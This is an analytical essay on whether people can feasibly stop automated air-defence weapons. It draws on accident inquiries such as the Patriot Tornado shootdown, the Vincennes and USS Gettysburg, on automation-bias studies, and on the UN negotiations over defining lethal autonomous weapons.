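Military necessity still matters where a rule allows for it. Military considerations help determine which precautions are feasible, and military advantage is one side of the proportionality test. A few rules also contain explicit exceptions, such as the 1907 Hague Regulations' ban on destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. With three missiles inbound, the commander can cite military pressure to explain why she didn't suspend fire to investigate an unidentified blip, but not to justify firing at an aircraft she knows is an airliner.

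### Self-defence, and the time before a war

Article 51 of the UN Charter (not Article 51 of the Protocol) allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs against it, but this right does not change the rules on how the state may fight. In a 2001 judgment reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that who used force first is irrelevant to whether an attack on civilians was unlawful. An invaded country's gunners must therefore take the same care with the airliner as the invader's gunners.

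IHL's rules on attacks apply only once an armed conflict exists. Most lawyers think almost any deliberate use of armed force between states is enough, so if one navy fires a missile at another's ship, the rules apply before the missile lands. Violence between a state and an armed group has to be more intense, and the group has to be organised, so a smuggler flying a drone over an airport doesn't create an armed conflict.

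Until an armed conflict begins, the law is stricter about killing. Human rights law generally allows the police or the armed forces to use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life, and it does not let them shoot people on sight for being enemy soldiers. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation also requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, though this does not affect their rights under the UN Charter. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard.

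Many air defences are on alert in peacetime, when many airliners are flying and a missile attack is very unlikely. If the battery beside the town had been in automatic mode before any conflict began, its crew could not have relied on IHL's permission to attack military targets. They would have needed to show that firing was strictly necessary to save lives, which is very hard when the aircraft is unidentified and nobody has tried to contact it.

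## Whether people can use the stop in time: the record of air and missile defence

The law requires a crew to stop a mistaken attack only when they feasibly can. The best public evidence of what crews can do under pressure comes from official inquiries into air-defence accidents. In several of these accidents, people had a minute or more to prevent the shot and didn't, because they believed they were firing at an enemy. In another, a captain held his fire against an aircraft that then attacked his ship, killing 37 sailors.

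### Patriot in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the object's transponder and got no reply. The track met all the computer's criteria for such a missile, so they launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time from detection to shoot-down at less than ten seconds. The one-minute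 figure deserves more trust because the RAF's investigators had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder.

A lot had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler type of transponder check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around it. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon fired by itself.)

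The inquiry concluded that if the crew had just delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew didn't have to work out what the object was themselves. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The full report is secret, and the public summary doesn't describe what the Patriot crew did just before the launch. Between these two incidents, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it.

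The Defense Science Board nonetheless called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, probably destroyed all nine, and lost nobody to them. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

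### Guns that leave no time to react

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an army exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. It swung round and fired towards the guns beside it, killing nine soldiers. Early press reports blamed the gun's computer, but the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. Guns of this type fire about 18 rounds a second, so even a soldier with a hand on an emergency switch would probably have been too late to save the first victims. The accident is a good argument for physical barriers that keep a gun from swinging towards its own side, but it is weak evidence about whether people can correct a computer's choice of target, because no computer had chosen the target here.

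In February 1991, Iraq fired missiles at a group of American and British warships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and mistakenly fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died. The frigate's crew could have switched the gun off afterwards, but they had no realistic chance of preventing that burst.

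### When people were the ones who got it wrong

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the ship's captain decided to shoot it down. All 290 people aboard died. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defences by two political scientists, reconstructs the decision from the Pentagon's inquiry and later accounts.

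The ship's crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent it several warnings and took its silence as a sign of hostility, though its pilot was probably not listening to those channels. They also told the captain that it was descending when their equipment showed it climbing, and the officer who should have checked this did not.

The mix-up may have started when Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 after that would have seen the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending.

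Automation therefore contributed to the mistake, but a person made the decision to fire. Aegis worked as designed and could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Bode and Watts think the complexity of working with such a system was the deciding factor. That plausibly explains the confusion over the track number, but it explains the captain's decision less convincingly. The captain of USS Sides, another American ship nearby, had the same radar data, thought the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter, and didn't fire. His specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the same moment as the Vincennes launched its missiles.

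Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. It had just attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq and expected the United States to retaliate. A Tor-M1, a short-range air-defence vehicle, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iranian commanders, headquarters had repeatedly warned the crew that cruise missiles were on their way, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. He had about ten seconds to interpret the data. He tried to ask for permission to fire, couldn't get through, and fired anyway. Iranian investigators later found that the crew had moved the vehicle without properly realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction.

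The airliner was no threat, so waiting another minute would have done no harm. The operator had only ten seconds to decide because he thought it was a missile. This makes it hard to write a rule that relaxes human control only when time is short, since a crew that misidentifies an aircraft will also misjudge how much time they have.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer should not have confused them. If so, an automatic mode that fired only at cruise missiles might have spared the airliner. But they also cite an account in which the Tor's automatic mode targets everything not identified as friendly, which would have been no safer.

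In both disasters, an off switch could have helped only if someone with better information than the person who wanted to fire had been able to use it.

### What happened when a ship held its fire

An attack the year before had given the Navy reason to be nervous in 1988. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi fighter for about an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The fighter then fired two Exocet missiles, which killed 37 American sailors and wounded 21.

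The Stark's captain had waited too long to treat an aircraft as hostile, and the Navy responded by giving captains in the region much more freedom to shoot. The looser rules made captains less likely to repeat his mistake but more likely to treat a harmless aircraft as hostile, as the Vincennes did 14 months after the attack on the Stark. After the Vincennes disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that a captain's first responsibility was to his ship and crew, and that captains who believed they were under threat were expected to act aggressively.

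Automatic defence against missiles was a possible alternative to looser rules about aircraft. The Stark's Phalanx was in standby when the missiles struck. In automatic mode, it might have stopped at least one of them without the captain having to decide whether the Iraqi pilot was hostile. Letting a gun fire by itself at objects moving like missiles is a much smaller step than letting a ship fire at unidentified aircraft.

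### Five minutes without a cease-fire

The most detailed recent case comes from the Red Sea, where the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles on the night of 21 December 2024. At around 11:25 p.m. universal time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

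The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, then another missile heading for them. They switched on their afterburners and prepared to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports no major injuries.

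The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and the people on watch didn't know. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

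At 11:25, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed signs that a supposed cruise missile was a friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group, did not order anyone to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the ship ignored or didn't hear other calls to cease fire.

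The second missile left about a minute after the first, so a very quick order might have prevented the second launch. The Gettysburg had stopped firing by the end of the five-minute delay, but nobody could have known in advance that it would. If it had kept firing at one jet a minute, the delay would have put several more crews in danger.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators blamed the captain and judged his decision imprudent given the information he had. The published accounts attribute the decision to him, not to an automatic mode. So this was another human decision based on bad data, and the people with better data had no quick way to overrule it.

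As far as the public knows, American and allied ships made few such errors in the Red Sea. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an unidentified drone that turned out to be American, but both missiles failed. By the time the Gettysburg arrived, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year, and none of the attacks is known to have hit an American warship.

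### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

On 2 March 2026, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking Kuwait, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that one of the pilots was shot down again over Iran about a month later.

US Central Command at first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which sounded like another Patriot accident. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had mistaken the jets for enemies and fired three missiles, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify this. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*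 (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has since counted all three jets as friendly-fire losses. If the Journal is right, the incident is not evidence about automated defences, but it does show that a human pilot can repeatedly mistake friendly aircraft for enemies.

On 4 December, the US military announced that an American F-16 pilot had ejected near Oman and was in good condition. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reports that investigators are examining whether friendly fire brought down the jet, but have not confirmed it.

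### How much time the crews had

| Case | How it happened | Time to act | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Captain held fire, Phalanx in standby | About an hour watching the jet | 37 |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Captain chose to fire | 4 minutes | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew fired at a target the computer had misclassified | About 1 minute | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | System misclassified the jet, procedures largely automatic | Not public | 1 |
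| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical failure of a gun | Probably under a second | 9 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator fired, probably in manual mode | About 10 seconds | 176 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain chose to fire | About 1 minute between launches | 0 |

Except at Lohatla, the crews whose timings are public had at least ten seconds, and most had a minute or more. So these accidents are not good evidence that defences are too fast for people to stop. Most of the crews had time to stop but saw no reason to, because their information was wrong or they misread it. More time would have helped the Tornado only if the Patriot crew had waited before firing.

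They also tell us little about the fastest defences, such as active protection on tanks.

### Why supervisors trust the machine

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems. In automatic mode, many close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. They argue that decades of such use have made it normal for people to have very little say over individual targets, even though states say they want "meaningful human control".

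Besides the ability to abort, they would require anyone supervising such a weapon to understand how it chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know what is happening around it, and to be able to question its choices. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked all three to some extent. They had learned to recognise generic threats but not false alarms, they had no direct link to headquarters, and the Army had taught them to trust the computer.

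Their catalogue is weaker evidence of how often crews run these weapons automatically, because it relies partly on manufacturers' marketing and armies keep their rules of engagement secret. The authors acknowledge both problems.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems as an Army engineering psychologist. Bode and Watts rely heavily on his findings. He writes that Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what the system does. Yet the Army became so confident in it between the two wars with Iraq that it cut crews' training and used less experienced people. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

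Supervising a machine is also a difficult job. The operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, and attention drifts. Then they have to understand a complicated situation within seconds, using skills the machine normally makes unnecessary. Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but he thinks this may mean little more in practice than having "a warm body" at the console.

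CNAS (2017), which published Hawley's paper, attributes the 2003 accidents to a mix of human and machine failures. That seems fairer than blaming either alone, because the computer misclassified the Tornado and the crew had a minute to question that classification.

Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's output **automation bias**. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students perform simulated flying tasks. Half had only the gauges, and half also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and prompted the students. When the aid failed to report an important event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew that the gauges were always right.

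An earlier experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, published in 1993, suggests one cause. Volunteers flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People may therefore find it harder to supervise a machine whose performance seems constant.

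In a 2024 study closer to the military problem, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while people who knew a little trusted it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new weapon could therefore make its operators more likely to trust it too much.

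None of these volunteers thought a missile was about to kill them. Fear might make an operator trust the machine more, or fire before the machine recommends it, as seems to have happened over Tehran. The Vincennes's equipment correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew didn't trust it enough.

### What a list of accidents leaves out

When an operator notices that a target is an airliner and cancels the shot, no public inquiry follows. Accident reports can therefore show that stops sometimes fail, but not how often they work or how often the weapon was right and no stop was needed. Bode and Watts chose the most prominent disasters, which help explain how supervision fails but are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

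Patriot's error rate in the 2003 war looks very different depending on whether it is measured against engagements or flights. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, which is a good reason to doubt any given launch. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one in 20,000, so it rarely harmed friendly pilots. Neither figure includes the wrong shots that crews prevented.

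Successes are difficult to count too. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation later put the overall rate at less than 9%. If the lower figure is right, a crew that wrongly stopped a Patriot launch in 1991 would usually have lost nothing, because the interceptor would have missed anyway.

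To find out whether human stops do more good than harm, one would need a record of every engagement a system proposed, what the operator did, and what the target turned out to be. Militaries could compile such a record from their own logs, including those from exercises, but none is public.

### When a veto does more good than harm

Without those records, a simple model can at least show what the answer depends on. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real weapon. Suppose a weapon is about to fire at a track, and a supervisor can veto the shot. Let *p* be the chance that the track is hostile, *v* the chance that the supervisor vetoes a wrong shot, and *w* the chance that they veto a correct one. *F* is the loss from shooting something friendly, and *H* the loss from letting a threat through. The veto helps if:

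(1 − p) · v · F > p · w · H

The left side is the harm that vetoes prevent on average, and the right side is the harm that they cause. Suppose that the two kinds of loss are equally bad, and that the supervisor catches half of the wrong shots (*v* = 0.5) but also stops one in twenty correct ones (*w* = 0.05). For every 1,000 tracks that the weapon is about to fire at:

| Chance that a track is hostile | Friendly aircraft saved | Threats let through | The veto |
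|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10 | 49 | harms |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | helps slightly |
| 0.20 | 400 | 10 | helps |

The break-even point is about 0.91, so this supervisor does more harm than good in a saturation attack but is very valuable on an ordinary day near an airport.

Patriot's record in 2003 falls near the break-even point. Nine of the ten objects it engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, but the only object it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Eleven engagements are far too few to prove anything, but they suggest that a veto on the same weapon may be worth much more for one class of target than for another. An army could let a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for anything it classifies as an anti-radiation missile.

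The result also depends heavily on how many people each mistake would kill. If the friendly aircraft is an airliner with 290 people aboard, and a missile that got through would kill 37 sailors, the veto helps unless the chance that the track is hostile is above 98.7%. If the aircraft is a fighter with a crew of two, the veto helps only when that chance is below about 35%. *H* should also be lower if another weapon might still stop the missile, or if the vetoed weapon would probably have missed.

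Time pressure makes the supervisor less accurate. Someone who has half a second and vetoes almost at random will stop about the same share of correct and incorrect shots. If shooting a friendly target is as bad as failing to shoot a hostile one, such a veto helps only when most of the targets are friendly. With complete automation bias, the supervisor trusts the machine every time and never vetoes anything, so the veto does no good but also no harm.

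The model leaves out repeated faults and suspension, so a crew whose vetoes do more harm than good may still need to be able to suspend the weapon.

### What training, displays and staffing can change

Better training can help a supervisor catch more wrong shots or stop fewer correct ones. In the model, either doubling *v* or halving *w* raises the break-even point from about 0.91 to 0.95. So teaching crews when to leave the weapon alone is as important as teaching them when to stop it.

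Practice should include false alarms, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly seen. Parasuraman's experiment suggests that simulators should also vary how often the computer is wrong, so that operators don't get used to it being right. After the 2003 accidents, though, the Army made Patriot crews' training only slightly longer and changed little else about it. Tests at the Army Research Laboratory that could have led to better training did not go as planned.

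Crews also have to practise with the friendly aircraft they might shoot at by mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, including a problem identifying friendly aircraft, which also affected other ships.

Some of the cheapest improvements are to displays. After the Vincennes disaster, a seven-year research project led the Navy to redesign parts of the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. *Machine Failing* (2024) links that disaster and the Patriot accidents to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. It also quotes a Navy review of a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. The review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

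A display should make it obvious when the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft has stopped working. The people on watch on the Gettysburg didn't know that theirs had, and neither did the Tornado's crew. The RAF's inquiry led to recommendations that the cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure, and that someone check each aircraft's transponder after take-off. A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the engagement without anyone having to veto it. Cameras can also help, at least in clear weather. Thales, which makes the French Crotale air-defence system, says that an infrared camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they can't do from a dot on a radar screen.

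Adding people helps only if they have different information. A second operator looking at the Patriot's screen would have seen the same symbol for an anti-radiation missile. After 2003, the Army required Patriot crews to get specific permission to fire from the Air Force, which knows where its aircraft are. The rule added information, but Hawley says it "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to ask.

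It would be faster to let the weapon fire without permission and give the power to stop it to someone who knows better where the friendly aircraft are. On the Gettysburg's radio circuits, this could have worked like the naval gunners' order of "silence", which anyone who sees a danger may give. The pilots, the lawyer or an air controller could then have halted the missiles without waiting for the battle watch captain. If the order lapsed automatically, a mistaken call would do less harm.

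## Whether a rule can tell defence from attack: the UN negotiations

An army can decide for itself to let a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles and to require approval for everything else. But a treaty needs wording that rival states can apply to each other's weapons, and diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on that wording for years.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Experts from the member governments have met since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a text.

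The main draft in the UN negotiations has no separate rule for defence. A government that wants to avoid restrictions on its missile defences can try to loosen the draft's requirements for autonomous weapons, or to narrow its description of the weapons it covers.

### "And/or"

The group's December 2025 working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). One is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

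A state could do this by fitting a switch, an automatic stop or both. With only an automatic stop, it could set a ship's gun to stop after ten minutes and give the crew no way to switch it off sooner. The wording "and/or" therefore lets a state replace a human stop with an automatic one even where a switch would be easy to fit. The ICRC would accept that replacement only where a human stop isn't feasible.

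The wording makes sense for weapons that nobody can contact, such as sea mines, because a rule that always required a human to be able to stop the weapon would ban them. But the drafters could have let an automatic stop replace a human one only when people cannot contact the weapon. That would have allowed sea mines while still requiring that a human be able to stop the ship's gun.

The draft's wording on deactivation is also vague, because it doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon or how quickly. Deactivating a weapon means shutting it down, so the draft would require something close to the ability to suspend it, rather than a veto over individual shots.

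The owner of a land-based Phalanx could interpret the automatic option even more loosely, claiming that the gun's self-destructing rounds already count as such a mechanism, even though the gun would go on firing.

The draft also says that states should restrict a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, confine it to a defined perimeter, and make sure it can't significantly change its own mission. These limits would reduce the damage from a gun that couldn't be switched off, but nobody could stop it if an air traffic controller called to say that an airliner had just strayed inside its perimeter. The draft presents the whole list, including deactivation, as measures that states should take "inter alia", or among other things, so a government could argue that it may skip deactivation if it does enough of the rest.

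### What the September report kept

The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested that delegates stop the clock.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's description of autonomous weapons and its affirmation that the law requires human control and judgement, but complained that Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The adopted version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It also covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered international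 law in general.

The loss of "design" is probably the most serious of these cuts for the ability to stop a weapon. If the text covers only the use of weapons, an army that bought a gun without an off switch can more easily say that stopping it was never feasible.

Some provision for deactivating weapons probably remains in the adopted text. On 31 August, Nigeria's delegate said the group's June draft included "timely deactivation or neutralization", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN's transcripts of the talks are automatic and not official records, so the delegates' exact words may differ slightly. According to the transcript for 3 September, the chair didn't mention deactivation when he went through the main changes in his revised draft, and it isn't on Human Rights Watch's list of cuts. None of these accounts quotes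 the adopted sentence, so it is unclear whether "and/or" is still in it.

### Capability or purpose

The December draft includes a "characterisation", the diplomats' term for their description of which weapons count. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, as Phalanx does in automatic mode. The draft adds that a weapon can count even if its only use is to destroy objects, so a navy couldn't exclude Phalanx on the grounds that it shoots at missiles.

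Before the group adopted its report, the chair read out an understanding for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. The description therefore depends on what a weapon can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

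Most of the proposals from that final week were about killing. On 31 August, China asked the group to specify that these weapons are designed to kill people and able to do so. Russia wanted to count only weapons that cause a person's death when they engage a target, while the United States and India wanted to add "with lethal force". Each version would probably have left out most missile defences, since a gun that destroys a missile doesn't normally kill anyone. The chair's statement rejects these proposals and also covers claims of defensive purpose. If a weapon's purpose doesn't matter, it can't be excluded from the description for being designed to defend, or for not being designed to kill.

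The convention has had trouble before with defining weapons by their purpose. Its protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. White phosphorus shells can cause severe burns, but armies buy them mainly to make smoke, so many governments treat them as outside the protocol. India told the group that "primarily designed" had led to disputes, but thought "designed to" would be different. That seems optimistic, because a manufacturer could truthfully describe a border gun as defensive to avoid the rules.

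A test based on capability also has problems. The Super aEgis II sentry gun would meet a test of capability alone even in the manual mode that its customers chose. But the characterisation also excludes a system when the people carrying out an attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. A Phalanx whose operator fires it by hand at an object on the screen is therefore arguably excluded, while the same gun in automatic mode is covered. This is sensible, but it depends on a setting that no foreign inspector can see.

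A weapon used against a group of targets is harder to classify. Switzerland warned that a "specific group" might mean all the tanks in a populated area over a long period. The chair recorded that the term means something narrower, such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If the attackers choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks which members to hit, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

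Suppose a ship's radar shows twenty missiles, and an officer orders the computer to destroy those twenty. She has chosen a specific group, so this use probably falls outside the characterisation, even though the computer decides when to shoot at each missile. If she orders it to destroy anything fast that comes from the east in the next half hour, she has chosen only a class of targets. If an airliner appears five minutes later, the second order might cover it, but the first doesn't.

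Pakistan's delegate pointed out that a weapon doesn't become illegal just because it fits the description. A supervised Phalanx could comply with every measure in the December draft, because it has a chain of command, operates in a small area, and has an off switch and settings that the crew control. A navy therefore doesn't need an exemption to keep such a gun, though it might want one in case a later treaty requires a human veto over each shot.

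### What governments wanted to leave out

India proposed the broadest exemption. Its 2025 paper for the group, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposed excluding all weapons "already in use" with a human in or on the loop. It also proposed regulating only weapons designed for use against humans, and leaving automatic deactivation to states as a voluntary safeguard.

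This exclusion would protect nearly every missile defence now in service and favour the countries that already have them. If a navy bought a new gun next year that worked exactly like Phalanx, its lawyers would have to argue about whether "already in use" refers to a type of weapon or to each country's own stock. A similar argument would follow every software update. Because a human with only half a second to react still counts as "on the loop", the exclusion would also cover some weapons whose supervisors can do very little.

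China has proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons partly by whether humans can switch them off. In 2018, it told the group that these weapons have at least five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The others include killing indiscriminately and learning beyond what humans expect. Hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy has all five.

On its own, the termination test in China's definition would exclude any weapon that people can stop from the category of lethal autonomous weapons, whereas the ICRC wants people to be able to stop the autonomous weapons that a treaty covers. The test would give manufacturers a good reason to fit an off switch, but any switch would be enough, however little time the operator had to use it. The treaty's limits on area, targets and time would then not apply to the weapon. At the August session, China also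 argued that "emerging technologies" shouldn't include weapons that have existed for a long time.

Turkey was more concerned about what a weapon does when its operators can't communicate with it. On 31 August, its delegate objected to a change in one of the measures on human control. She warned that it could affect weapons that need some autonomy to finish their mission or defend themselves when communications are poor or under electronic or cyber attack. Just before the group adopted the report, Turkey gave its interpretation of paragraph 36D, which appears to be the measure against weapons changing their own missions. Turkey said the paragraph still allows autonomous self-protection within limits that a person authorised beforehand, and that human control doesn't mean constant direct control. The chair agreed to record the statement, but this doesn't commit other states to it.

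When the radio link is down, nobody can suspend the weapon, so authorising its use in advance is a reasonable substitute. But an authorisation for "self-protection" needs to limit which targets the weapon can attack. A drone that shoots down the missile chasing it endangers few people. If it attacks the radar tracking it, it may kill the radar's crew, and the person who authorised the mission three hours earlier never saw them.

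The United States exempts some supervised defences from senior review under its own directive, but it didn't ask for a matching exemption when it commented on the characterisation in August. Apart from its request about the phrase "with lethal force", it mainly asked for the text to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, finds and engages the target. Russia had a related concern and wanted the characterisation to include weapons whose sensors, control posts and launchers are in separate places, as they usually are in a large air-defence battery.

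Russia also rejects the idea behind the measures. At a preparatory meeting later in September, it said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government that holds this view doesn't need a special rule for defence, because it could remove the human ability to stop any of its weapons, defensive or not.

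Israel has long argued at the talks that existing law is enough and that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians by making weapons more precise. It abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Israel built Iron Dome and Trophy, so it has as much to lose as any country from a rule that slows interceptions, but requiring that humans be able to suspend a battery wouldn't slow them.

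### Three hard cases

The proposals would sort weapons quite differently. The table shows how each proposal would sort them if it were the only test and every weapon listed could choose its own targets.

| Weapon | Capable of choosing targets (the chair's reading) | Designed to kill people (China, 2026) | Impossible to terminate (China, 2018) | Not already in use under human supervision (India) |
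|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Border gun that fires at people | Covered | Covered | Exempt if it has an off switch | Exempt if already in use and supervised |
| Munition that hunts missile launchers | Covered | Arguable, since launchers have crews | Exempt if someone can recall it | Covered if nobody supervises it |
| Anti-aircraft gun that escorts an advance | Covered | Exempt against drones, arguable against crewed aircraft | Exempt | Exempt if already in use and supervised |

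A border gun that fires only at people who intrude is defensive, but it doesn't face the shortage of time that makes missile defence a special case. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s takes about 36 minutes to cover the two miles at which South Korea's SGR-1 could detect them by day. Even someone who sprints the last 200 metres at 6 m/s takes 33 seconds, which is enough time for a guard to look at a camera and decide whether to fire. Reacting in milliseconds wouldn't let the gun save anyone either, because it can't shoot down bullets.

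There is also more to decide, because the person might be a soldier trying to surrender, a deserter or a lost farmer. A car bomb leaves less time, but guards who spot a car 400 metres away, approaching at 20 m/s, still have 20 seconds to decide about one vehicle. So a human can usually approve each shot from a sentry gun, and an exemption for "defensive" weapons would remove that check where it would do the most good.

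Sri Lanka and the Holy See joined the ICRC in asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC warned that police and border forces might adopt such weapons too. The narrowing from "international law" to IHL matters most for these uses, because human rights law, not IHL, governs the use of force on a border between two countries at peace.

India's proposals are inconsistent. The main concern in its paper is machines that kill humans, but the exclusion it proposes would cover a supervised gun that kills humans if an army had already put it into service.

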